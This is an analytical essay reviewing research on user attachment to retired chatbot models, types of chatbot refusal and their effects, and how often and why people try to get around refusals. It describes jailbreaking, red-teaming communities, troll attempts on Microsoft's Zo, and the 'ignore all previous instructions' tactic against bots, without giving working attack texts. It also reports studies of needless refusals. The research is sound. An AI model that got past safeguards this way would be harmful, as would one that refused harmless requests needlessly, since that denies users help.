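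*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the nine days around GPT-4o's first removal. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. The emotional posts often used the language of bereavement. One user, who had given the chatbot a name, wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". For this person the companion was the model itself, and a different model in the same app with the same chat history could not replace it. Other users complained about lost work, including a creative professional who called the model a business partner and described its removal without notice as a huge blow.

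Many posts objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, about half also spoke of users' rights or choice, compared with 15% of the posts that complained less strongly or not at all about losing a choice. Lai concludes that taking away the choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only 31 such posts and words such as "forced" and "rights" naturally go together. But the conclusion fits OpenAI's concession, which restored the choice of model without withdrawing GPT-5.

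The second withdrawal of GPT-4o produced more posts than the first. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. About 40% of the intelligible posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 2% of intelligible posts were mainly about alternatives. The category that includes trust also covers feeling safe and supported, so these posts don't show that users thought GPT-4o was more accurate.

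OpenAI put more weight on practical uses in its explanation. In its January 2026 notice, the company said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style (OpenAI, 2026). Wu notes that OpenAI had elsewhere presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements. The company therefore saw part of what some users were mourning as a fault it had corrected.

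Neither set of posts shows how common such attachment was. Lai's came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, which posted about ten times each on average. By the time of the retirement, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers, but it still suggests that most people had moved on or had never had a strong preference. The posts also don't follow individuals from first use, so they don't show how long attachment took to form or whether the most upset users recovered within a week.

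Users had reacted similarly to changes in companion apps. Lai describes earlier research on two such cases. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users experienced it as their companion's death. Some users of an app called Soulmate tried to recreate their companion elsewhere after it closed. The GPT-4o case was new because people had formed such bonds with a general-purpose assistant.

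### Growing trust, fading novelty or finer judgement?

The evidence for growing trust comes mostly from people who chose a companion chatbot and kept using it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Skjuve and colleagues in which Replika users' relationships with the chatbot deepened in trust and self-disclosure over time, though the study had only 25 participants and their patterns varied a good deal. The continuing Character.AI users also fit this trend. Trust here means confiding in a chatbot and feeling safe with it, and none of these studies shows that users become more willing to believe a companion chatbot's factual claims.

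Novelty fades most clearly when researchers choose the chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which participants had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. They gradually liked it less and told it less, and by the end they didn't see it as a friend. The experiment predated ChatGPT, and a chatbot that couldn't keep up a conversation would have lost its appeal quickly. But Kirk and colleagues' participants also tired of a friendly manner, even though their chatbot was far more capable. This decline is probably typical of casual users and people who try a chatbot for company without much need of it. It affects the chatbot's charm more than its usefulness, since ratings of helpfulness held steady.

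Selection may largely explain why the Replika users differed from Croes and Antheunis's participants. People who find a companion dull stop using it and never appear in a study of established relationships, whereas a paid participant has to finish all seven conversations. Both findings could hold for the people studied, and a new user can't know in advance which group they will belong to.

People who often use chatbots for study or work seem most likely to get better at judging when to trust them. Hümmer and colleagues' respondents judged reliability separately from data safety and acceptable use, and the programming students whose trust often rose at first and later fell may have been learning where the assistant failed. The evidence is thin, but such improvement is plausible wherever users get the kind of feedback that helped people resist a wrong chatbot in the experiments by Jones and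 colleagues. Programmers get this feedback whenever their code fails to run, but someone who confides in a companion chatbot about their marriage rarely does, so little corrects their trust even as they become more attached.

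## How do users react when a chatbot refuses?

The UK survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) found that 28% of respondents had tried to circumvent a chatbot's restrictions. One reason people do this is to get information the chatbot refuses to give. Many refusals are needless because the user asked for nothing harmful. A chatbot has little to go on besides the wording of a request, and a novelist and a stalker may ask the same question, so a rule strict enough to stop the stalker will sometimes block the novelist too.

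*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from interviews with people who use chatbots for mental health support. A man told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, though he could have had a couple when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He had wanted to talk about ageing, and he felt "infantilized".

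### Four kinds of refusal

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with a cold remedy, and its safety rules discourage advice about a person's own medicines. The chatbot could refuse in several ways.

| Type | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with reasons | "I can't answer that, because it depends on your medical history." |
| Redirection | "I can't advise you on your medicines, but I can explain how to read the label." |
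| Partial compliance | "Many cold remedies already contain a painkiller, and it's best not to take the same ingredient twice." |

The last reply is relevant and true, but the user can't tell from it whether these two products are safe together or that the chatbot is withholding information.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared these four types with a full answer. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific. Each person asked two questions to each of four simulated chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. The researchers assigned a harmless motive for one question and a malicious one for the other. For example, "How do vaccines work?" could come from a medical student or from someone writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful. For some participants, the chatbots answered the harmless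 requests and refused the malicious ones. For others, they did the reverse. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance.

After each reply, participants answered ten questions on a scale from 1 to 7, including how ethically appropriate the reply was, how satisfied and frustrated they felt, and whether they would use the chatbot again. The table shows the difference in average rating between each type of refusal and a full answer.

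| | Ethically appropriate | Satisfaction | Transparency | Would use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −0.62 | −1.41 | −0.94 | −1.21 | +1.11 |
| Refusal with reasons | −1.45 | −2.68 | −1.10 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −1.71 | −2.74 | −1.77 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Flat refusal | −2.36 | −3.45 | −2.63 | −2.98 | +2.85 |

Participants liked flat refusals least on every measure, and partial compliance cost less than half as much satisfaction. Giving reasons helped most with transparency.

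Partial compliance may have succeeded partly because participants didn't recognise it as a refusal. They rated it 1.3 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 3.1 to 4.2 points for the other three types. They also considered it the most transparent kind of refusal, although Zheng and colleagues had designed it to create "an illusion of compliance". Users who don't know that something is missing have no reason to look for it elsewhere. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees called softer refusals "camouflage" and preferred flat ones, which she found shaming but could at least recognise.

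A chatbot could instead give the general information and say what it was leaving out. Redirection comes closest to this, and participants liked it much less than partial compliance. But the redirections offered help with a related topic rather than general information on the original one, so we can't tell whether participants disliked the open refusal or the less relevant help.

### Does the user's intent matter?

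The type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness (effect size 0.219), while the user's motive explained 0.04% (effect size 0.0004). Everything in the analysis together explained only 23%, so most of the variation came from other things, such as differences between participants.

Participants may have considered motive even though its effect size was tiny. Suppose everyone gave a 6 to answering a harmless request and a 2 to refusing it, and did the opposite for malicious requests. Both motives would average 4, so motive would have an effect size of zero even though every rating depended on it. A better test compares answering harmless requests and refusing malicious ones with doing the reverse. Participants rated the first pattern 0.38 points more appropriate. This difference explained 1.3% of the variation, which is small but about thirty times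 the figure for motive alone.

Added together, Zheng and colleagues' more detailed estimates imply that people with malicious motives rated every type of refusal except partial compliance as more ethically appropriate and more satisfying than people with harmless motives did. They imply that a flat refusal seemed about 1.1 points more appropriate when the user's motive was malicious, and a refusal with reasons about 0.6 points more. Yet the researchers write that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals.

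Participants were also only pretending to have these motives, and the researchers couldn't check whether participants stayed in role. Someone playing a fraudster might rate a refusal as a fraudster would, or as an honest observer would.

### What do people think chatbots should refuse?

At the end of the experiment, participants chose which of the four kinds of request, if any, chatbots should refuse, and they were more tolerant of some kinds than of others. Yet when they rated actual replies, the kind of request explained only 0.5% of the variation in ethical judgements. On average, they considered a full answer more appropriate than any refusal, even when the motive was malicious.

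The two tasks concerned different kinds of requests, so the results are less inconsistent than they look. The final question described blatantly inappropriate requests, such as asking for someone's Social Security number or trying to spread misinformation. The experiment used questions that seemed harmless, including ones about the benefits of a balanced diet, classic jokes and current travel restrictions. Someone can want chatbots to refuse to write anti-vaccine propaganda and still see nothing wrong with an accurate account of how vaccines work, whoever asks for it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people react to needless refusals, but much weaker evidence about how they react to refusals of dangerous requests.

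Zheng and colleagues also argue that a chatbot's behavior shapes what people believe it should do. Their main evidence is that ethical ratings depended on the type of reply. But participants were rating the reply they had just seen, so different replies would have received different ratings even if nobody's standards had changed. To detect a change in standards, the researchers would have needed to ask participants what the chatbot should do before they saw its reply.

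### How chatbots refuse now

Developers have moved away from flat refusals, but not towards partial compliance. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful requests and used another model to classify the replies. The models refused 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, and most of the rest cited the model's rules. GPT-4o, one of the older models, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. In 39% of refusals, the model also provided some safer help. Only 4% of all replies partly complied, meaning they delivered a recognisable piece of what the user had asked for.

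Training may discourage partial compliance. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score replies during training. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models and found that they often ranked partial compliance lowest.

An ethical reason may be better than none, but it usually implies that the user asked for something wrong. That is fair when the request is harmful, as in Li and colleagues' tests, but unfair when the chatbot has misread an innocent question. Apologies might soften the implication, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have largely stopped making them. Their models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, and those from early 2026 in 4% or fewer. Li and colleagues didn't collect users' reactions, so their results don't show how people react to the newer style.

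### When a filter breaks the story

In role-play, a refusal interrupts a story that the user and the chatbot are creating together. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied Character.AI, where users write characters for others to talk to. They analysed 2,078 Reddit posts and the descriptions of 2,468 characters. The descriptions of 63% of the most popular characters set up an intimate relationship with the user.

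Many users complained that the platform's filters interrupted the story. A filter might cut off a reply halfway through or at the climax of a scene, and some users said that even cuddling and kissing now triggered it. They also found the filtering inconsistent, since characters could still make degrading remarks about gender or disability. Some blamed the filters for making characters duller in general. A few asked other users how to get around the filters.

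A smaller group had the opposite complaint, that their characters turned conversations sexual or romantic unprompted, sometimes in stories about parents and children. Some users found this merely annoying, but one posted a chatbot's description of coercive sex with a warning to others who might find it distressing.

Both groups objected because they didn't get the story they wanted. A stricter filter would help the second group at the expense of the first, and a looser one would do the reverse. Kieserman and colleagues suggest letting users hide characters intended for intimacy, or labelling those characters with warnings, as fan-fiction sites do. This would let adults choose, but a label can't guarantee what a character will do later in the conversation. These complaints come from public posts, so we can't tell how common either one is.

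### Is satisfaction a fair test of a safety rule?

Character.AI also shows why a company shouldn't set its safety rules by counting complaints. Many of its users were probably teenagers, and the filters were presumably there to protect them. In October 2025 the company announced plans to ban under-18s. A filter that kept sexual content from a 15-year-old might disappoint that user and still work as intended. In other cases the person at risk is someone other than the user, such as the target of a fraud, and a survey of user satisfaction wouldn't include them.

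People can also be more satisfied with a reply that serves them worse. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 US adults rated replies to 18 general questions. The replies were right answers, wrong answers, or refusals in which the chatbot said it was unable to answer. Participants rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, but they were still about one and a half points more satisfied with a wrong answer than with a refusal on a five-point scale. The researchers conclude that dissatisfaction alone is not enough reason to relax a system's refusals.

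Users' opinions of a refusal may also improve with time. Tang and colleagues had 32 users and 21 mental health professionals rate examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.5 for the short-term effect and 4.1 for the long-term effect. These were predictions from a small group, but one user they interviewed had been angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, and later thought it had been right.

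Satisfaction is a better guide when developers are choosing between two refusals that withhold the same information, because they can use the less frustrating one without reducing safety. Flat refusals and refusals with reasons withhold nearly the same information, and the comparison between them favours giving reasons.

### Do needless refusals teach people to ignore all refusals?

Defenders of user satisfaction reply that if a chatbot often refuses harmless requests, its users may learn that refusals mean nothing and disregard the ones that matter.

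Users can reasonably dismiss refusals from a chatbot that often refuses harmless requests. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are risky, and that a chatbot refuses 9 of them along with 5% of the harmless ones, or about 50. Only 9 of its 59 refusals, or 15%, would be warranted, so a user who dismissed every refusal would usually be right. If the chatbot refused only 0.5% of harmless requests, or about 5, then 9 of its 14 refusals, or 64%, would be warranted, and users would have much more reason to take them seriously.

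There is little evidence that people learn this. Nahar and colleagues varied how often their chatbot refused. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when the chatbot refused 2 of the 18 questions, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when it refused 4, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. Participants may have begun to discount the reasons, as the reply predicts, or tired of reading the same two stock phrases. Other results fit the reply less well. Without reasons, participants disliked refusals about equally at both frequencies, and their overall opinion of the chatbot was about the same whether it refused often, rarely or never. The chatbot also refused for lack of knowledge rather than for safety, and the researchers measured ratings, not whether anyone disregarded a refusal.

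Evidence from other studies is suggestive at most. Users could learn the same lesson from false reasons for refusing as from needless refusals, and *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found that the reasons GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for refusing were not always correct. Tang and colleagues interviewed one user who switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused, and another who came to accept that the chatbot was trying to be safe but "still felt like nobody could help me". The switch to Gemini shows that the refusal did not stop that user, but not that earlier needless refusals were the cause.

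If the reply is right, the harm would fall mainly on people who mean well. A person about to combine two medicines might take a refusal as advice not to, unless the same chatbot had refused to discuss ibuprofen the week before. Someone planning a fraud would not take a refusal as advice in either case.

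## How many users try to get past a refusal, and why?

About two-thirds of UK chatbot users who remembered a refusal had tried to get past it, according to a survey that Kathrin Grosse and Nico Ebert ran in June and July 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. Most other research on circumvention covers people who publish their attempts, so this survey provides the best available estimate for ordinary users.

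Grosse and Ebert used Prolific to screen 3,270 UK adults who closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. The main survey covers 906 weekly users, but the results on refusals include only 834 of them.

| | People | Share of the 834 |
|---|---|---|
| Had never met a refusal | 483 | 58% |
| Had met a refusal | 351 | 42% |
| Had met one and tried to get the refused output | 231 | 28% |
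| Had met one and had not tried | 107 | 13% |

The paper variously describes the 231 people as a fourth, over a quarter and nearly a third of users. They are 28% of the 834, 25% of all 906 and 66% of the 351 who had had a request refused.

If the participants were typical of weekly users, about one in ten UK adults (28% of 36%) was a weekly user who had tried this by mid-2024. The true share of weekly users may be lower, because people on Prolific may have more experience with AI than other people in the UK, just as American Prolific users have more than other Americans.

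### What the survey counted

Participants first said whether a chatbot had ever "intentionally refused an answer or a task". Those who said yes were then asked whether they had ever tried to make it produce something it had "intentionally refused to at first".

The 28% includes much more than most people would call jailbreaking. Someone who reworded a harmless question after a misunderstanding would be counted, as was a participant who explained, "I knew that it had interpreted my input incorrectly". Some of the reported refusals may have been technical faults, since 47 people said they had noticed a refusal because the chatbot gave an error.

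The question is also too narrow. It leaves out people who tried to get forbidden output but were never refused, perhaps because their first attempt succeeded, and people who had forgotten being refused.

Of the 231 people who had tried, 114 had done so once and 117 more than once. The questionnaire offered only "once" and "frequently", so someone who had tried twice had no accurate answer. The paper reports that the second group tried "several times", which is probably more accurate than "frequently".

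Grosse and Ebert report how often people challenge safety rules, but they didn't ask whether the attempts worked.

### Fun, curiosity and information

Participants could give more than one reason for trying. Of the 231, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities or limits, 121 did it for fun and 120 wanted the information.

Many people had mixed motives. The paper reports that 191 people had one motive, 65 had two and 38 had three, which would make 294 people in all. The figures add up to 231 if 126 people, rather than 191, had one motive and two gave only some other reason. On that reading, nearly half of those who tried had at least two reasons. A user might, for example, start by wanting an answer and carry on because it had become a game.

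The survey can't show how many people meant harm. Respondents could choose fun, information, exploration or "other", and a person planning a fraud could truthfully choose information. Even with a more specific option, few people would admit to such a plan in a survey.

People often have innocent reasons for wanting information that a chatbot refuses to give. One participant was writing a book with a chatbot's help and needed a gory scene. Some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed felt insulted or watched after a refusal, which is a reason to try again unrelated to testing the system. Zheng and colleagues measured only opinions of the replies, so their study doesn't show whether the way a chatbot refuses affects how often people try again.

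Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of these attempts better than "jailbreaking". That description fits the people who were curious or having fun better than those who wanted a particular answer. They also point out that attempts with harmless motives can still cause harm. An employee who is only curious could do damage if the company's chatbot has access to payroll or customer records.

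### Who tries?

Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried. The 231 people who had tried included 168 of the 520 men in the sample (32%) and 60 of the 380 women (16%). Of those 60 women, 21 (35%) named fun as a motive, compared with nearly 60% of the men who had tried, but this difference could be due to chance.

People who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots were more likely to have tried to get past a refusal. Very new users and very long-standing ones were also more likely to have tried than those in between. Age made no clear difference.

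Grosse and Ebert then tried to predict who would attempt circumvention from all these characteristics together, but the model was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). This is puzzling because the gap between men and women is far too large to be due to chance in a sample of 900, and a model of the same people should have picked it up. The model may have covered only people who had met a refusal. If so, men may meet more refusals than women but respond to them in much the same way. The paper doesn't give enough detail to check this.

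The result for skill is also ambiguous. Skilled users may be more confident about trying to get past a refusal, or they may have become skilled by experimenting with the chatbot's limits. They may also use chatbots more and therefore get more refusals.

### How often do attempts appear in conversation logs?

Attempts to get past a refusal make up a much smaller share of recorded conversations. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave people free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. They collected about a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024, then searched them for the seven most prominent circumvention texts that users had copied from the web.

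These texts appeared 9,845 times, from at most 1,297 addresses, or 0.6% of the total. The count is a maximum because it includes an address once for each text it used. Just 211 addresses sent the most common text 3,903 times, an average of 18 times each.

The 0.6% is a low estimate of how many users attempted circumvention, because it leaves out everyone who used their own words or a less popular text. Several people can also share an address, and one person can use several, so the number of addresses may not match the number of people. The service was free and required no account, so it may have attracted unusual users.

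The logs and the survey are consistent with each other. Grosse and Ebert asked whether people had ever tried, by any means, while Zhao and colleagues counted particular texts on one service. Suppose 100 users each had 300 conversations in a year, and 28 of them tried twice. More than a quarter of users would have made an attempt, but only 56 of the 30,000 conversations, or about 0.2%, would contain one.

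The amount of offensive language in users' messages is a poor measure of how often they try to get past a refusal. Automated filters flagged about 10% of users' messages in *WildChat* as toxic, and 89% of those flagged by OpenAI's filter were sexual. Many of the people who sent them may have been writing erotic stories without trying to get past a refusal. Deliberate attempts can also be polite, so a filter for toxic language can miss them.

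*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) has this problem. It counts a conversation as an attempt if the user's message is toxic, and as a successful one if the chatbot's reply is toxic too. Its more useful finding comes from a hand-read sample of conversations from testing events at DEF CON, a hacker convention, and from a website where people shared their "wildest" ChatGPT conversations. Even there, people were mostly asking general knowledge questions or finding out what the system could do, rather than attempting circumvention.

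The companies that run chatbots could produce much better figures. Piet, Chow and colleagues explain in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) that user traffic would be the most accurate test of software for detecting attempts, but researchers can't get it because of privacy restrictions. They instead built their own collection of 3,900 attempts and 19,650 ordinary requests. Because they chose that mixture, its share of attempts, about one in six, doesn't show how common attempts are among users' requests.

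### Has circumvention become more common?

No known survey from 2025 or 2026 repeats Grosse and Ebert's questions, so there is no good evidence on whether a larger share of users now tries to get past refusals. Many more people use chatbots than in 2024, which has probably raised the total number who have ever tried. The share could have risen or fallen, because it depends on how many users meet a refusal and how many of those try to get past it, and both may have changed. Newer users may be less curious about the technology than the early enthusiasts were, and developers have changed what their models refuse and how they refuse it.

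The logs provide little evidence of whether attempts to get past refusals have become more or less common. In *WildChat*, the share of toxic replies from the chatbot fell sharply after June 2023, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to an update by OpenAI, so the drop does not show that fewer people were trying.

There is better evidence that the texts people share have changed. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their collection and tested it on later months. The share of attempts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months in 2023. But we can't tell how many people use these texts from the number of different texts in circulation.

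*Do Anything Now* (2023) examined 7,308 accounts that had posted prompts online and found that 803 had posted prompts meant to get past refusals. Of these, 79% had done so only once, while 28 accounts had kept working on such prompts for more than 100 days. The paper concludes that most people who share these prompts are amateurs. A few committed authors may therefore supply many users who never write their own, which would fit the repeated copying in *WildChat*.

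### Playing with the system and testing it

People were trying to get past ChatGPT's rules within weeks of its launch, often as play. *Interrogating AI* (Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng, 2025) analysed 372 randomly chosen posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, all written by 9 January 2023. More than half (201) described playful use, such as asking the chatbot for nonsense stories or for its opinion of humanity. In 27 of these playful posts (13% of them, and 7% of the whole sample), users tried to trick the chatbot, mostly to get around its restrictions.

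Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng regard play as a way for people to make sense of an unfamiliar technology. For someone new to chatbots, finding out what one won't do is one way to learn what it is. This explanation is plausible for December 2022, but it may apply less to people who have used chatbots for years. The sample of Reddit posts is a poor measure of how often people tried to trick the chatbot. People post what they expect others to enjoy, and the researchers replaced posts that had since disappeared or that Reddit marked as unsuitable for work, which probably removed some attempts.

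Interviews from the same winter describe more committed users. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were prominent in online discussions of how to make language models fail, or whom other interviewees had recommended. Their employers ranged from Microsoft and Google to a cannabis farm. The researchers call the activity red teaming, a military term for playing the enemy to find weaknesses in one's own defences, and define it as manual, collaborative and "limit-seeking", without malicious intent. The main motives were curiosity and fun, and some interviewees also hoped to make the models safer.

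Inie and colleagues found no malice in their interviews partly because they studied people who shared their results openly. They acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime, and a fraudster who had found a weakness would have good reason to keep it secret. The interviews are good evidence that many enthusiasts have harmless motives, but not that circumvention in general is harmless.

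An earlier chatbot attracted a more hostile group. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) examined the logs of 2,000 people who talked in 2016 and 2017 to Zo, a Microsoft chatbot presented as a 21-year-old woman. The researchers classified 16% of those who did more than try Zo briefly as trolls. The typical troll wanted to get Zo to say something offensive and then post it online to embarrass Microsoft. The researchers balanced the sample across platforms and levels of use, so 16% isn't an estimate for all of Zo's users.

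Grosse and Ebert's questionnaire did not include embarrassing the company as a motive, though some trolls would presumably have described their motive as fun. The wish to embarrass a company may matter less now that offensive chatbot output is no longer new, but there is no comparable recent study.

### Freeing the model, or controlling it

Some online communities that share circumvention texts for chatbots often describe the model as being freed from its constraints. The word "jailbreaking" became popular among iPhone owners who removed Apple's limits on what their phones could run, many of whom believed people should control the devices they own. Ackles and Whitson (2026) argue in *Blind Compliance* that people who share circumvention texts have adopted both the word and the values.

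Ackles and Whitson think this description is misleading. Removing Apple's restrictions from an iPhone gives the owner access to the operating system underneath. They argue that a language model has no equivalent "true self" under its safety rules. A text that gives the model a new character adds another role for it to play, chosen by the text's author. If they are right, the user hasn't released anything but may still have obtained output that the developer meant to withhold.

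In a preprint from November 2026, Ackles and Whitson compare the dynamics of one widely shared text to coercive control, the pattern of domination that the sociologist Evan Stark described in abusive relationships. Stark argued that abuse is often a continuing pattern rather than separate violent acts. Ackles and Whitson find similar features in the text, including monitoring, isolation and rules that don't allow refusal. They argue that training a model to win users' approval makes it vulnerable to this kind of pressure.

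The authors don't judge the intentions or morals of people who use such texts, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. They read only one text and say that not all their conclusions apply to other kinds of circumvention. Rewording a question about medicines doesn't resemble the pattern they describe.

A harder problem is that coercive control is wrong largely because the victim lives in fear and loses the freedom to leave. Without a claim that the model can suffer or lose anything, the comparison doesn't explain why the resemblance in language should trouble anyone. Ackles and Whitson reply that the exchange re-enacts the dynamics of abuse regardless of what the machine experiences. That might matter if rehearsing control over a chatbot affected how people treated each other, but their paper offers no evidence on this and does not claim to.

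The comparison is more useful as a criticism of the liberation story. People can say they are freeing a model while writing instructions that demand its complete obedience. Both descriptions also treat the exchange as a relationship between two parties, which someone breaking into a phone would have little reason to do.

### Exposing bots on social media

Sometimes the person trying to override a chatbot's instructions isn't its intended user. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) describes people on social media who suspect that a political account is run by a language model and reply to try to make it publicly stop following its instructions. The authors call this a peaceful way for citizens to resist propaganda, because it shows other readers that the account is automated without removing any of its posts.

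This stretches the meaning of circumvention, because the user is trying to override the instructions of whoever runs the account. Those instructions may conflict with the developer's rules, so exposing a propaganda bot could help the developer.

Day and colleagues present an argument rather than data. Their example is a popular screenshot that they label as unverified, and they don't estimate how often people do this or how often it works. They note that a bot that resists the attempt could look more human. They also think a mistaken accusation does little harm, which seems optimistic, since a real person in a political argument may dislike being publicly treated as a machine.

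### Does seeing a mind in the chatbot play a part?

Some people try to persuade a chatbot, deceive it or set it free, which are things one normally does to a person. The studies in this section don't show whether these people think the chatbot has a mind, because none measured both that belief and attempts at circumvention in the same people. Grosse and Ebert, for example, did not ask about minds.

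A simpler explanation, as with politeness towards computers, is that developers build chatbots to respond to ordinary language, so arguing with one may be the most obvious way to change its output. People can argue for the same reason they type questions in full sentences, without any opinion about what the program feels.

The interviews by Inie and colleagues mostly support this explanation. The most common metaphor people used for attacking a model was a fortress with walls to get around, followed by an object that one can push. Only a few metaphors treated the model as a captive or servant. One interviewee liked the phrase "trying to provoke language models" but remarked on its anthropomorphism. Others compared attacking a model to casting spells or called the models demons, and one of them said such terms made the activity more interesting. These people could use the language of minds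 and magic without taking it literally.

In the Zo logs, Brinkman and Grudin identified a small group of users who tried to undermine Zo and "break her down", in ways that reminded the researchers of brainwashing. The researchers write that these users either didn't realise Zo couldn't be affected this way or didn't care. Those who didn't realise it may have believed that Zo had a mind to break, while the others were acting out a fantasy. A few of these users were among the most engaged in the study. They talked to Zo daily and noticed small changes after software updates, so they probably knew they were dealing with software.

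Many users who wanted sexual conversation with Zo made her refusals part of the role-play. They treated a blocked message as coldness on her part rather than a rule set by Microsoft, and cast her as a character who would warm to them in time. This gave them a reason to keep trying. It is the clearest sign of a link between anthropomorphism and circumvention, but it comes from role-play with a chatbot that had a name, an age and a personality, and it doesn't show that the users believed Zo had feelings.

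Comparisons between groups give little support to the idea that seeing AI as human-like encourages people to circumvent refusals. Cheng and colleagues found that American women used more human-like metaphors for AI than men did, yet British women were half as likely as men to have tried to get past a refusal. However, the two samples come from different countries, and men and women may differ in other ways that matter, such as how often AI refuses their requests.

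Believing that a chatbot has a mind could also affect people in opposite ways. Someone who thinks it can suffer might want to free it from its rules, or might think it wrong to deceive it. If both reactions were common, a survey could find no overall link between this belief and attempts to get past refusals, even if the belief strongly affected what individuals did.

Trust may matter more, at least for people who want information. Someone who keeps asking after a refusal presumably expects a useful answer, and so trusts the chatbot's knowledge but not its judgement about what to withhold. Grosse and Ebert didn't ask people about this, or whether they believed the answers they eventually got.

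An experiment could directly test how believing that chatbots have minds affects circumvention. Researchers could show people the videos Chen and colleagues used, have a chatbot refuse a few harmless requests, and record who tried again and what they wrote. If the belief encourages circumvention, people who watched the companion video should try again more often than those who watched the machine video. If it only affects people's manner, both groups should try again equally often, but the companion-video group should plead and apologise more.
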